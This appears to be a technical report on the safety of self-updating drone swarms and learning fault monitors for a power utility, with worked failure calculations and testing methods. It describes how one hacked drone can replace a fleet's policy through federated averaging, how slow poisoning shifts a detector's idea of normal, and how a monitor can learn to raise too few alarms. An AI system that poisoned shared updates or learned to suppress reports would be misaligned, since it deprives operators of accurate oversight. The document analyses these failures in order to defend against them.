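Suppose each drone has a 1% chance of failing on a mission. If all failures were independent, the fleet would almost never lose many drones at once. Now suppose that a tenth of the risk comes from causes that affect the whole fleet, such as a mistake in the shared policy. Each drone then has a 0.9% chance of failing for reasons of its own, and there is a 0.1% chance that all 50 fail together:

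- The chance of losing ten or more drones through independent failures is about 2.6 × 10^-11.
- The chance of losing all 50 to the common cause is 10^-3, or about 40 million times higher.

If the fleet flies four missions a day, the common cause destroys it about once every 250 days. Independent failures would destroy ten or more drones in one mission only about once in 26 million years. The average loss is half a drone per mission with or without the common cause, so the utility couldn't detect the problem from that average.

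The one-tenth share is an assumption, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. Even if only a millionth of the risk came from a common cause, losing all 50 drones at once would still be over 100 times more likely than losing ten independently. Adding drones reduces the risk from independent failures but not the risk from a common cause.

### Three drone shows

The calculation assumes that a common cause takes out every drone, and accidents at drone shows suggest that it often takes fewer. Show drones follow routes that people have programmed, so no self-modification was involved in any of these cases:

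| Show | Reported cause | Drones lost |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, July 2023 | Wind above the drones' limit | 427 of 500 (85%) |
| Orlando, December 2024 | Errors in setting up the show | 43 of 498 (9%) |
| Sydney, May 2026 | A radio problem, according to the operator | 89 of about 1,000 (9%) |

The Orlando accident is the closest case to a bad shared update, although people caused it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, nobody had sent the drones the file with their final flight paths. The show was also rotated by 7°, which put the drones' flight boundary too close to the audience. The drones rose in uneven layers and collided while moving to form the first picture.

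One drone hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. In its final report, published in September, the NTSB found that the show area was 59 feet (18 m) out of place and that the drone was moving at about 45 miles per hour when it struck him, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). The NTSB attributed the misplacement to a wrong centre point in the show software, according to WFTV's *NTSB* (2026).

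The pilot let the show continue after losing control of 43 drones because he thought intervening could create more hazards. The other drones finished the show and landed. The setup errors affected the whole show, but most drones happened not to be in another drone's path. The operator has since locked its flight settings and requires someone to verify them independently, which amounts to a release check.

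In Sydney, the fault appeared after take-off. The ATSB (2026) records 89 drones lost in collisions with water and the ground on 25 May, with no injuries. The cause is still uncertain, and the ATSB expects to finish its investigation in the last quarter of 2026. The operator, Skymagic, told the press that some drones had made failsafe landings because of "compromised positional accuracy" (LBC, 2026). Six of them came down on boardwalks and a bridge (Cove, *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*).

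In a statement quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*, Skymagic blamed an unforeseen change in radio frequency. It said the pilots stopped the whole fleet in mid-air, checked that it was stable and brought the unaffected drones home. If that account is right, the order to hold position gave the pilots time in Sydney, whereas in Melbourne the wind prevented the drones from holding position.

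Three accidents can't establish how often mass failures happen, because nobody investigates the drone shows that go well. They do suggest that the share of drones lost to a common cause varies widely and depends on whether the surviving drones still have a safe place to go.

### Collisions and overloaded neighbours

A fault can spread physically when one drone hits another or leaves it with too much work. To measure this, let R be the average number of further drones that each failing drone brings down. If R is below 1, a single failure leads to an expected total of

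1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

A swarm contains physical faults when R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is well below 1. With R = 0.5, the swarm loses two drones on average after one initial failure, including the first drone, and with R = 0.9 it loses ten. If R is 1 or more, the failures can continue until few drones are left.

Spacing has a large effect on R. In Melbourne, where the drones flew very close together, the ATSB found that 45 were reporting errors 15 seconds after launch and over 400 within about two minutes. Many of them were probably reacting to the wind rather than to a neighbour, so the count alone isn't enough to estimate R. The utility's drones fly much farther apart and have pairwise safety filters, which should make collisions rare unless many filters fail together.

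Overload is a less obvious way for a fault to spread. Suppose 50 drones are spaced along a line of towers, and each inspects ten towers but has enough battery for 12. If one drone drops out and the swarm divides its towers among the other 49, each gets about 0.2 extra towers, which is harmless. But if its two nearest neighbours take five each, they have 15 and run out of battery. If they then pass on their own work in the same way, the overload travels along the line in both directions.

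Engineers can prevent this by limiting each drone to 12 towers. The two neighbours would then each take two more and leave six uninspected. A self-modifying policy might remove the limit, because on most days drones inspect more towers without it. The limit therefore belongs in the frozen part of the software.

### How a false reading spreads

A drone can also affect others through the values it sends them. Swarms often use *consensus*, in which drones repeatedly average their values with their neighbours' until they agree. Suppose the utility's drones use it to decide whether the wind is above their 10 m/s limit. The true speed is 12 m/s, but one drone has a stuck sensor and keeps sending 4 m/s.

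A single average of all 50 readings would be 11.84, which is close enough. But if every drone hears all the others and replaces its value with the new average each round, while the faulty drone keeps sending 4, the healthy drones' value after n rounds is

4 + 8 × 0.98^n

The fleet's shared wind estimate falls below 10 after 15 rounds, and the whole fleet then treats the wind as safe. After 103 rounds the estimate is below 5. The faulty drone is only one of 50, but it reports the same value every round while the others keep adjusting theirs toward the group's.

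*Resilient consensus* limits this influence. Engineers choose F, the number of faulty neighbours to tolerate. In each round, a drone discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest below its own, then averages the rest with its own. With F = 1, the healthy drones discard the 4 and stay at 12.

This method works only if the drones have enough connections. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two non-overlapping groups of drones, at least one group includes a drone that hears r or more drones outside its group. If no healthy drone hears more than F faulty ones, a (2F + 1)-robust network is enough for the healthy drones to agree on a value within the range of their original readings.

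To tolerate one faulty neighbour, the network must be 3-robust, which requires every drone to receive readings from at least three others. Drones spread out along a transmission line might each be in range of only the nearest drone on each side. The utility would then have to give them longer-range radios or route the readings through a ground station, which could become a common point of failure.

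Resilient consensus also assumes that faults are few. If ice blocks the sensors of several neighbouring drones in the same way, a healthy drone may receive more than F false readings and discard the true ones. Resilient consensus can also discard a correct reading because it is unusual, such as the one sent by the first drone to meet a gust. A safer rule for wind would let any drone land based on its own reading, even if the other drones' readings differ.

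### How a bad update spreads

A bad policy update can remain in the other drones after the drone that sent it has landed, whereas a false reading usually stops mattering once its sender leaves the network.

Suppose the fleet combines its learning by federated averaging. A faulty or hacked drone wants, in effect, to replace the current policy θ_old with a harmful one, θ_bad. If the other 49 send no change and this drone multiplies its change by 50, the average becomes

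(1/50)·[49θ_old + θ_old + 50(θ_bad − θ_old)] = θ_bad

One drone has replaced the policy of all 50 in a single round. An ordinary sensor fault would rarely produce such a large change, and a server can easily cap the size of each drone's contribution. If the cap for one weight is 0.1, a single drone can move the shared value by only 0.002 a week. But it can move the value in the same direction every week, and if the other drones' data doesn't offset this, the weight will have moved by 0.1 after 50 weeks.

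Another defence is to use the median of the contributions for each weight instead of the mean, so that one extreme value has almost no effect. But the median can also discard useful experience that the drones were meant to share. Suppose three drones encounter snow and each raises a weight by 0.8, while the other 47 leave it unchanged. The mean rises by 0.048, but the median stays the same. To tell useful updates from faulty ones, engineers would need to examine why the three drones differ, for instance by testing their updates on images of snow.

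The median also does not help if most drones learn the same wrong thing, such as a weaker response to gusts after months of calm weather. Their contributions would look normal because they agreed with one another.

An update can also spread quickly. If each drone that has an update passes it to one other drone every minute, the update can reach all 50 in six minutes. People on the ground might not notice the first drone's behaviour in that time, let alone trace it to the update.

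None of the drone makers discussed earlier has documented a flight in which a drone learned, so the rate of such faults in real fleets is unknown. The calculations show what can happen under averaging, but not how likely a damaged sensor is to produce an update that gets past a size limit or a median.

Engineers may also be wrong about which units can reach one another. If they disconnect a suspect drone from the network used to share updates but leave it connected to the planning agent, the agent could save the drone's mistaken advice in its notes and use it to plan missions for the other 49.

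### Varied policies, staggered updates and quarantine

The most direct protection against a common-cause fault is to give the drones different policies. The utility could train five policies and put each on ten drones. If each policy has a 0.1% chance per mission of a fault that disables its whole group, the chance of losing at least one group rises to about 0.5%, but the chance of losing all five is 10^-15 if the faults are independent.

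The five policies probably wouldn't fail independently. Engineers would train them on much the same data and test them in the same simulator, so they could share a weakness. If a tenth of each policy's group-wide risk is common to all five, the chance of losing the whole fleet is 10^-4. That is ten times better than with one policy, but far worse than the 10^-15 that independence would give. Butler and Finelli's warning about separately written programs also applies here, since nobody could run enough tests to prove independence at such low failure rates.

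Variety also slows testing, because each policy collects only a fifth of the fleet's flight hours. Ruling out a failure rate of 10^-5 per hour for each policy would take about three and a half years of nonstop flying instead of eight months. The drones would still need identical rules for passing one another, so it makes more sense to vary what they do alone, such as how they interpret images or respond to a weak motor.

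Staggered updates keep a mix of old and new policies in the swarm for a limited time. If the utility updates ten drones a week and a fault takes three weeks to show up, 30 drones will have the bad policy by then, compared with all 50 after a simultaneous release. Updating every fifth drone along the line would also help, because each newly updated drone would have neighbours on the old policy that could take over its work. But staggering won't reveal a fault that appears only in the first winter storm.

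Quarantine is meant to stop a fault after it has appeared. *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots* describes robots that flash their lights, as some fireflies do, so that neighbours can detect one that no longer works. This works for a dead robot, but a robot with failed motors or a drone with good hardware and a harmful policy may keep flashing.

The beacon experiment suggests that when a swarm can detect a partial failure, it should turn it into a complete one. If an e-puck with failed motors switched off its infrared signals, the others would treat it as an obstacle. Self-repair should then take about 387 seconds, as it does with a dead robot, instead of 879. In Bjerknes and Winfield's model, the shorter repair time raises the reliability of a 50-robot swarm from 27% to 90%, ignoring the time needed to detect the fault. A drone can't shut down in mid-air, but it can land and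 stop contributing readings and updates. Until it lands, its neighbours should ignore any it sends but still avoid hitting it.

If each drone in a fleet of 50 checks four neighbours once a minute and mistakes a healthy neighbour for a faulty one once in every 10,000 checks, the fleet will quarantine about 1.2 healthy drones an hour. Requiring three neighbours to agree would almost eliminate these errors if the neighbours made them independently, but neighbours that share a policy might all make the same mistake. In the worst case, 49 drones install a bad update, one misses it because its radio is off, and the 49 quarantine the only healthy drone because it behaves differently from them.

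Each drone should therefore check its neighbours' behaviour against fixed rules, such as a maximum speed near a tower, rather than compare it with what the rest of the swarm is doing. A bad update can't change these rules, although they won't cover everything a drone might do wrong.

### The records that would settle it

To find out whether a swarm contains faults, an operator would need to record every failure with its time, the drone's position, its policy version, and the updates and messages it had recently received. Investigators could then separate drones that failed on their own from those that another drone brought down, and estimate R for each kind of spread. Drone-show operators already collect some of this data. In Orlando, every drone stored its flight data on a memory card, and the NTSB obtained about 42 cards from recovered drones.

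The part of the risk that all the drones share would take longer to measure. The utility would need about 3,000 missions without a mass failure to be 95% confident that the chance of one is below 10^-3 per mission. At four missions a day, that takes about two years with an unchanged policy. If the policy changes every week, the fleet completes only 28 missions per version, enough to rule out a chance above about 11% with the same confidence.

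An operator could learn how shared updates spread much sooner by planting a harmless one. Engineers could change one drone's policy so that it blinks its lights in a new pattern, then record how many drones copy it, how quickly they do so, and whether an order to quarantine the first drone arrives in time. They should repeat the test with the size limit, the median and staggered updates. They should also plant a useful change that only three drones have learned, because a defence that blocks both changes has the same effect as turning sharing off.

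## Can a monitor that keeps learning still raise the alarm?

Unlike a drone that flies badly, a model that gets worse at reporting hot joints may leave no visible evidence, because a drop in reports looks the same in the control room as a line in good condition. The harm comes later, when an unrepaired joint fails.

A monitor can fail to raise the alarm because it keeps updating its definition of normal, even without a software bug, a hacker or a broken sensor.

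### A joint that warms by 0.14 °C a day

Suppose the monitor stores a normal temperature N for each joint. Every day it measures the joint's temperature T and raises an alarm if T is more than 3 °C above N. It then moves N by 5% of the gap between them:

N(t+1) = N(t) + 0.05·(T(t) − N(t))

Call the update rate a, the alarm threshold h, the joint's daily warming s and the gap g. Each day the update removes a fraction a of the gap, and the warming adds s:

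g(t+1) = (1 − a)·g(t) + s

The gap stops growing when the update removes as much as the warming adds, so it settles at s/a. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only if

s/a > h, or s > a·h = 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 °C a day

If a joint warms by 0.14 °C a day, the gap between its temperature and the stored normal temperature never exceeds 2.8 °C. After a year the joint is 51 °C hotter, but the control room has received no alarm because the stored normal temperature has risen almost as much.

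Real readings vary from day to day, so a gap of 2.8 °C would sometimes cross the threshold by chance. A joint that warms half as fast has a gap of 1.4 °C, so it is much less likely to cross the threshold, but it still gains about 26 °C in a year. The warming may also speed up, because heat can damage a joint further. If the excess temperature doubles every 90 days, the alarm eventually sounds, but by then the joint is about 22 °C hotter than it should be.

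### Keeping the old normal

The simplest repair is to keep the original value of N as a fixed reference and add a second alarm, for instance at 10 °C above it. Another is to run a second model that updates more slowly. At 0.5% a day with a threshold of 10 °C, its limit is 0.005 × 10 = 0.05 °C a day. The table gives the day of the first alarm for a joint that starts at its normal temperature:

| Warming per day | Gain in a year | 5% update, 3 °C threshold | 0.5% update, 10 °C threshold | Fixed reference, 10 °C threshold |
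|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 °C | 15 °C | never | never | day 251 |
| 0.10 °C | 37 °C | never | day 139 | day 101 |
| 0.14 °C | 51 °C | never | day 89 | day 72 |
| 0.20 °C | 73 °C | day 28 | day 58 | day 51 |

The slower model still misses some steady warming, though less than the original model does, while the fixed reference eventually detects all of it. The original model responds first to fast warming, so it makes sense to run it alongside one of the others.

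However, a fixed reference of this kind would flag every healthy joint if the air warmed by 15 °C between winter and summer. The updating model is used because it would adapt to the same change, about 0.08 °C a day, without raising an alarm. But one joint's temperature alone is not enough to distinguish seasonal warming from a slow fault.

A better fixed reference is the temperature that a healthy joint should have under today's load and weather. *Disentangling Slow and Fast Temporal Dynamics in Degradation Inference* (2025) describes a widely used method of this kind. Engineers train a neural network only on data from a healthy system to predict how the system should respond to given conditions. They then treat a growing prediction error as a sign of wear. For a bridge with no purely healthy data, the researchers had to use roughly the first tenth of each record. A utility with old equipment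 would have the same problem, because a joint that was already too hot on the first day would make the reference too high. The utility could also compare each joint with the matching joints on the line's other conductors, which have the same weather and usually a similar current.

### When normal really does change

Seasons are only one cause of drift. The utility may also buy new cameras, replace conductors or send more power down the line, and some of these changes are permanent. *Catching Every Ripple* (2026) defines an anomaly relative to the current normal, which changes over time. This works well for a new camera but badly for a worn joint, whose temperature can be typical of the past month and still dangerous.

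A detector that never updates produces more and more false alarms as conditions change, but one that updates may learn to treat a fault as normal. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems by testing five detectors on three industrial datasets that include staged attacks. Two of the datasets came from water systems called SWaT and WADI. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal readings in the training data, four of the five detectors flagged 78% to 80% of normal readings in the later SWaT data. At that rate, if the utility checked 1,000 healthy joints a day, it would get about 780 false alarms instead of ten.

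The team then updated each detector's reference every hour, using a 12-hour window of recent data and pausing the updates when alarms were unusually frequent. They scored the detectors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen moment during an attack looks more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector and data | AUC, fixed reference | AUC, updated reference |
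|---|---|---|
| GDN, WADI | 0.450 | 0.785 |
| FuSAGNet, SWaT | 0.848 | 0.921 |
| NSIBF, WADI | 0.886 | 0.823 |
| GeCo, SWaT | 0.887 | 0.518 |

GeCo, which builds a model of the process from normal operation, was the only detector that remained accurate despite the change in the SWaT data, flagging only 1.3% of normal readings. Updating its reference made it almost useless. Some of the dilemma may therefore come from the choice of detector, and a utility should look for one that stays accurate without updates before deciding to use one that keeps learning.

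Updating every detector barely raised the mean AUC across the 15 combinations of detector and data, from 0.751 to 0.759. Updating only the detectors whose typical error had stayed far above its training level raised it to 0.809. Updating worsened all eight combinations that this rule excluded.

However, the rule used the whole recording, which an operator would not have until afterwards. A long attack can also raise the typical error, as drift does. On recordings from a batch process, updating helped in only 5 of the 17 cases where the rule recommended it. These results are good evidence against updating by default, but they don't give operators a reliable way to decide when to update.

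*iADCPS* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for learning. Its detector adapts to changed equipment from a few new readings and also adjusts its own alarm threshold. The detector's F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, were 99.0% on data from a pump system, 93.1% on SWaT and 78.7% on WADI. To imitate equipment changes, the team removed five devices from the data or shifted the values of five by up to 5%.

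This method requires the new readings to be normal. That is a reasonable assumption just after technicians have installed and checked a new sensor, but on a line that has been in service for ten years, the utility wants the monitor to find out whether the latest readings are normal.

### When the fault becomes the baseline

*Staying Alive* (2025) reports that a model adjusted to a leaking valve after retraining that took less than two seconds on average. Its mean squared error was 1.08 with the leak, compared with 0.197 on validation data without the fault, and retraining reduced it to 0.196. This helps a controller, which now has an accurate model of the damaged machine. But a monitor that raises an alarm when the error is high would stop raising it while the valve was still leaking. The same update can therefore improve the utility's flight policy while causing its reporting policy to miss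 an ongoing fault.

Some designs adapt to faults on purpose. In *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks*, Li, Malialis and colleagues (2025) simulated a year of pressure readings in two networks. They treated blocked pipes as anomalies and slow leaks as drift. When the system detects drift, it raises an alarm and trains a new model, in some cases on 500 readings taken after the alarm (about ten days). The simulated leak continued for about seven months, so the new model treated it as normal. This helped the system detect a blockage during the leak, and the system outperformed three other methods.

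The design is sound as long as somebody acts on the drift alarm. If the operator dismisses it as a change in demand, the new model is unlikely to raise it again. A utility should therefore report every update to the model's "normal" values to its maintenance crew as a finding, with the old and new values. It can't rely on the EU and NERC rules on changes to ensure this, since a new stored temperature may not qualify as a change to the system.

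Repeated anomalies are also ambiguous. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025), several recent anomalies can trigger an update to the model of normal behavior. But five hot readings in a row from a power line may mean either that the line now carries more power or that a joint is failing.

*BALLAST* (2026), a proposed defence for industrial control systems, treats gradual pump wear as "a maintenance condition, not an attack". Its designers argue that slow wear gives operators time to service the equipment and retrain the model, which they estimate would take two to four days. However, operators could easily retrain the model and forget to service the pump. The designers also have not tested how the system's warning of tampered data behaves on equipment that is actually wearing out.

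Even a few mislabelled training readings can make a detector much less reliable. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, added attack readings to SWaT training data that was supposed to be entirely normal. When the added readings equalled 1% of the normal ones, four of the 11 detectors, all among the five best on clean data, fell from F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.88 to between 0.31 and 0.44. A simpler method based on principal component analysis started at 0.81 and never lost more than 0.05, even at 10%. These results suggest that a utility shouldn't choose a learning monitor by its score on clean data. The team trained each detector once, so the experiment doesn't show how errors build up over repeated updates.

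An intruder could also mislead a monitor on purpose, which researchers call *poisoning*. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) explains why detectors that train during operation are vulnerable. They are built to follow gradual change, so someone who can falsify sensor readings may be able to gradually shift what they treat as normal. The defences are much the same as for a worn joint. The operator needs a reference that the update rule can't alter and an occasional measurement from an instrument on a separate data connection. Both defences matter more if the drones share what they learn.

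### Drones that stop looking

A learning planner can also weaken the monitor by changing where the drones fly. Suppose the two halves of the line develop hot joints at the same rate, but last year the drones happened to find six in the east and four in the west. A planner that divides flights in proportion to past faults gives the east 60% of this year's flights. If each flight is equally likely to find a fault, the drones will on average find 60% of the faults there. The new data seem to confirm the plan, although last year's difference was due to chance.

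If the planner sends every flight to the half with more faults, the western half gets no inspections. Its record then shows no new faults, and a model trained on that record may rate the western joints as the safest on the line. Better image recognition would not help, because the drones take no images there.

The utility can prevent this by reserving a small share of its flights for a fixed rotation that the planner can't change. If it flies 200 missions a day and each covers ten towers, reserving two a day would cover all 500 towers every 25 days and leave the planner free to direct the other 99% of missions.

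The nearest real example involves human observers rather than a learning planner. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, flew over each of its transmission lines twice a year. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the utility's observers reported many trees that needed clearing in 2001 and 2002, but fewer problems in spring 2003. Despite the drop in reports, three major lines touched overgrown trees that August. The task force concluded that people in aircraft could not judge the distance between a tree and a line well enough, and called for ground patrols as well.

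### A reward for keeping quiet

False alarms have an immediate cost, because a technician has to drive to the tower. Months may pass before anyone discovers a missed fault, and they may never trace the resulting failure to the monitor. An update rule that learns from recorded costs will therefore tend to make the monitor raise too few alarms.

Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed hot joint costs 1,000. If p is the probability that a joint is faulty, the monitor should raise an alarm when

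1,000p > 1 − p, so p > 1/1,001, or about 0.1%

Now suppose that only one missed fault in 100 ever gets into the records. The average recorded cost of a miss is then 10, and the rule becomes

10p > 1 − p, so p > 1/11, or about 9%

The monitor would learn to ignore a joint with a 5% chance of being faulty, even though its alarm threshold should be about 0.1%. Its reported accuracy would improve, because technicians would make fewer wasted trips.

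Engineers still need to count false alarms, because staff who receive too many may overlook a real one. But they can prevent the update rule from changing the alarm threshold, or train the monitor only on joints whose condition somebody has checked independently. The random checks of unflagged joints suggested earlier would also let them estimate how many faults are missing from the records.

### Eighty-eight minutes without alarms in Ohio

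The blackout of 14 August 2003 showed that it can be dangerous for operators to take a lack of alarms as a sign of safety, although no learning system was involved. FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an event and delivered its last valid alarm at 14:14. The rest of the control system went on collecting accurate data, but the operators did not know that the alarms had stopped.

When the main server failed at 14:41, the stalled alarm program moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed it, but they did not check with the control room whether the alarms worked. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, they learned that the alarms had failed. By then all three lines had failed after touching trees, although none was carrying more power than its emergency limit.

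Neighbouring organisations had phoned with reports of trouble. When one called about a line that had briefly tripped, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant, partly because his own screens showed no alarm. The blackout began just after 16:00. It affected an area with about 50 million people and cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) traced the alarm failure to a fault in four million lines of ordinary C code. But the bug alone did not cause the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blames the decisions of people and organisations, and rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". FirstEnergy had not trimmed its trees, and its alarm software had failed before.

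The task force noted that an alarm system can also warn operators when it stops working, which FirstEnergy's did not. Such a warning would probably have helped in Ohio, but it wouldn't detect a monitor that has learned to treat a fault as normal, because that monitor is still running, accepting new data and reporting on time. To test it, the utility would have to give it a known fault and check for the alarm. The test should include a joint that warms by 0.1 °C a day, because a monitor that misses slow warming may still catch a joint that is suddenly 20 °C too hot.

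### What government agencies advise

The most relevant official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a voluntary guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Operational technology" means the computer systems that run physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. The US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from six other countries also signed the document.

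The agencies list model drift among the main risks. They also warn that alarm errors can distract operators and lead to further mistakes, and that staff who rely on AI may miss whatever it misses. They advise operators to:

- keep updating models with new data, partly to reduce false alarms and missed faults
- maintain a "known good state" that they can restore from a backup
- set thresholds for returning to a system without AI if performance falls too far
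- train staff to check the AI's output with other instruments or their own senses

Following only the advice to keep updating could make the utility's temperature problem worse. Combining it with a known good state comes close to the repair described above, provided engineers run the old model beside the new one instead of only storing it. The threshold for switching the AI off is harder to apply, because a monitor that misses faults seems to perform well until somebody finds them. The utility therefore needs the independent checks before it can use the threshold.

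The agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Under that advice, the utility's planning agent should not be able to decide by itself that a hot joint is harmless, as it effectively does when it saves a note to disregard afternoon readings.

### The record that would settle the dilemma

The updating experiments above mostly used test facilities, simulated networks or artificial equipment changes. They covered staged attacks and simulated faults, but the utility mainly worries about years of slow wear. It would need records from real joints on a working line to decide whether its monitor should learn.

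The utility could run three monitors on the same images for several years. One would stay frozen but allow for load and weather, another would update every day, and the third would update only after an engineer had approved the new normal value. As in shadow mode, the monitors wouldn't affect where the drones fly. For each joint, the utility would store the temperature, load, weather, alarms and every change to the normal value. Once a year, technicians would measure all the joints with separate instruments, without knowing what the monitors had reported.

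Real faults would be scarce. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses no more than one slow fault in ten, the utility would need to see it catch about 30 such faults in a row. If the utility has 3,000 joints and one in 1,000 develops a slow fault each year, 30 faults would take ten years to occur. Ten similar utilities that pooled their records could collect that many in one year, though they would need longer to see the effects of ageing equipment.

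The comparison should record how early each alarm came as well as whether it came, because an alarm the day before a joint fails is of little use. If the frozen monitor catches the slow faults and its false alarms stay manageable, the utility has little reason to let it learn. If its false alarms keep growing and the approved updates catch just as many faults, the utility should update the monitor, with an engineer checking each change. The daily updates would have to match both the frozen monitor and the approved updates on slow faults specifically, since a good overall score could come entirely from joints that heated up quickly.

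## What can tests before deployment show about a policy that will change?

The utility could learn a lot by running three monitors side by side for years, but it won't have that record when it decides whether to deploy a learning policy. Its evidence will come from tests of a policy that the system will later change.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, studies a learned warning system for taxiing aircraft and defines a model's failure probability as

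P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x)

Here x is an input, Pr(x) is how often it occurs, and 1_f(x) is 1 if the model f responds wrongly to x and 0 otherwise. Pai applies this to a model that does not learn while in use, so f stays the same. In the utility's fleet, updates change f, and the seasons change Pr(x).

Suppose the flight policy fails only in strong gusts, which occur on 0.1% of summer missions and 1% of winter missions. When engineers test it, it fails in 1% of those gusts. After six months of updates in calm weather, it fails in half of them.

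| Policy | Failures in summer | Failures in winter |
|---|---|---|
| As tested | 1 in 100,000 missions | 1 in 10,000 missions |
| After six months of updates | 1 in 2,000 missions | 1 in 200 missions |

A summer test would give the first figure, but the fleet would fly its first winter at a rate 500 times higher. The weather would raise the rate tenfold even for a frozen policy. The remaining factor of 50 comes from the updates, so the utility needs evidence about the update rule, the limits on what it may change, and the monitoring that should catch a bad change.

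### Simulation and the reality gap

Drone developers usually start in simulation and finish with real flights. The Technology Innovation Institute's *A Testing Framework for E2E Zero Trust, Secure, Resilient, and Safe Autonomous* divides testing into four phases. Engineers test each component alone, connect software copies of all the components to a simulated world, replace some copies with real flight hardware, and finally fly the drones. In the second phase, they can try storms and jamming that would be too dangerous to stage, and it is the only phase fast enough to cover months of policy updates.

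Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the *reality gap*. Few researchers have measured it for drone swarms. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 papers on swarms. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and only 1% tested more than three drones outdoors.

Trials of a collision-avoidance system for drones show what a simulator can leave out. Each drone calculates a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcasts the box to the others. If two boxes overlap, the drones take avoiding action. The first version of the code ran too slowly on the drones' small computers, and the radios were too unreliable for a central computer to do the checking. In the version that flew, each check took about half a second, mostly for broadcasting.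 Two drones closing at 20 m/s get 10 m nearer in that time, which a simulator with instant messages would miss.

Eight drones then flew together six times without colliding. These six flights rule out only a collision risk above 39% per swarm flight, by the 95% rule used earlier for test hours.

The simulator's errors can also build up when a policy modifies itself. If simulated gusts are 2% too weak, results for a frozen policy may be off by about 2%. A policy that retrains every week on simulated flights could adjust to the weak gusts each time. If the error compounded by 2% in the same direction every week, it would reach 67% after 26 weeks.

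### Searching for rare failures

*Fault injection*, the bench test suggested earlier for safety filters, means deliberately breaking something, such as a motor, a sensor or a radio link, and recording how the drone responds. Giacomossi and colleagues still have to do this on real hardware, so they have not yet shown that their design achieves the coverage it needs.

Engineers can inject only the faults they think of, and they can't try every combination of those. With 20 kinds of fault, there are 490,000 ways for two of the utility's 50 drones to have one fault each. Engineers should also leave some faults in place while the policy learns, because a drone may cope with a stuck wind sensor for ten minutes but fly badly after a month of training on the sensor's readings.

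*Adaptive stress testing* uses a search program to choose the disturbances. The program controls the simulated wind, sensor errors and other aircraft, and looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure:

maximise Σ log p(x_t) over sequences x_1, …, x_T that end in a collision

Here p(x_t) is the probability of the disturbance at step t. The program often learns by reinforcement, in which it is rewarded for bringing the drone closer to a collision and penalized for using improbable gusts. Suppose a collision requires three independent events that each happen on 1% of missions. Random simulation would produce the collision about once in a million missions. The search can find the events one at a time, provided each brings the drone measurably closer to a collision.

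Searching for the most likely path to a collision gives engineers an example to fix, but not a failure rate. If that path has a probability of 10^-7 and 1,000 other paths are about as likely, the total risk is about 10^-4. A search that finds no failures may have missed some that exist. Engineers have to search again after each update, though they can start with the sequences that made earlier versions fail.

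### Measuring how often a swarm breaks a rule

*Statistical model checking* does estimate a rate. Engineers write a requirement precisely, such as "no two drones come within 3 m of each other during a mission", and software checks it in many random simulations. They can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose they want to know whether the swarm breaks the rule on 0.1% of missions or on 1%, and accept a 5% chance of error either way. After n runs with k failures, they calculate

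S = k · ln(0.01/0.001) + (n − k) · ln(0.99/0.999)

and stop when S leaves the range from −2.94 to 2.94. Each failure adds 2.30 and each clean run subtracts 0.009. The engineers can therefore accept the lower rate after 326 clean runs, or reject it if they see two failures in the first 180 or so.

Sampling works the same way for 50 drones as for two, although simulating the larger swarm takes more computing. Rare failures are harder to test for, because ruling out a failure rate of 10^-7 per mission takes 30 million simulated runs without a failure. At that scale, errors in the simulator matter more than the number of runs.

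A *probabilistic model checker* calculates the probability from a simplified model of the swarm instead of sampling. If each of 50 drones can be in six states, the swarm has 6^50, or about 8 × 10^38, combinations of states. Engineers can reduce this to about 3.5 million by recording only how many drones are in each state. But this treats the drones as interchangeable, which they no longer are once each has learned its own policy.

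### AERoS and the robot cloakroom

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) combines such methods into a process for swarms. It adapts AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning, to *emergent behaviour*, which arises when robots interact, without anyone programming it directly. The paper's example is a swarm that stores and fetches jackets at public events.

| Stage | What engineers do | Example from the cloakroom |
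|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Identify hazards and set safety requirements for the whole swarm | Robots might block a critical path |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn the hazards into measurable limits, with and without faults | Less than one collision a day above 0.5 m/s |
| 3. Data | Choose the conditions, faults and measurements for the tests | Repeat the simulations with failed communications |
| 4. Behaviour | Design rules for one robot and test what the swarm does | Cap each robot's speed to prevent hard collisions |
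| 5. Verification | Check the swarm against each requirement with a suitable method | Use a probabilistic model for robots that stop moving, and simulation or physical tests for faulty wheels |
| 6. Deployment | Test real robots and log differences from earlier tests | Run a trial where robots can't get in the way of emergency services |

The second stage also limits how much worse the swarm may perform when robots fail. For example, if a tenth of the robots lose all communication, hard collisions must rise by less than 0.1%. At every stage, engineers add their results to a safety argument and return to an earlier stage if they find a problem.

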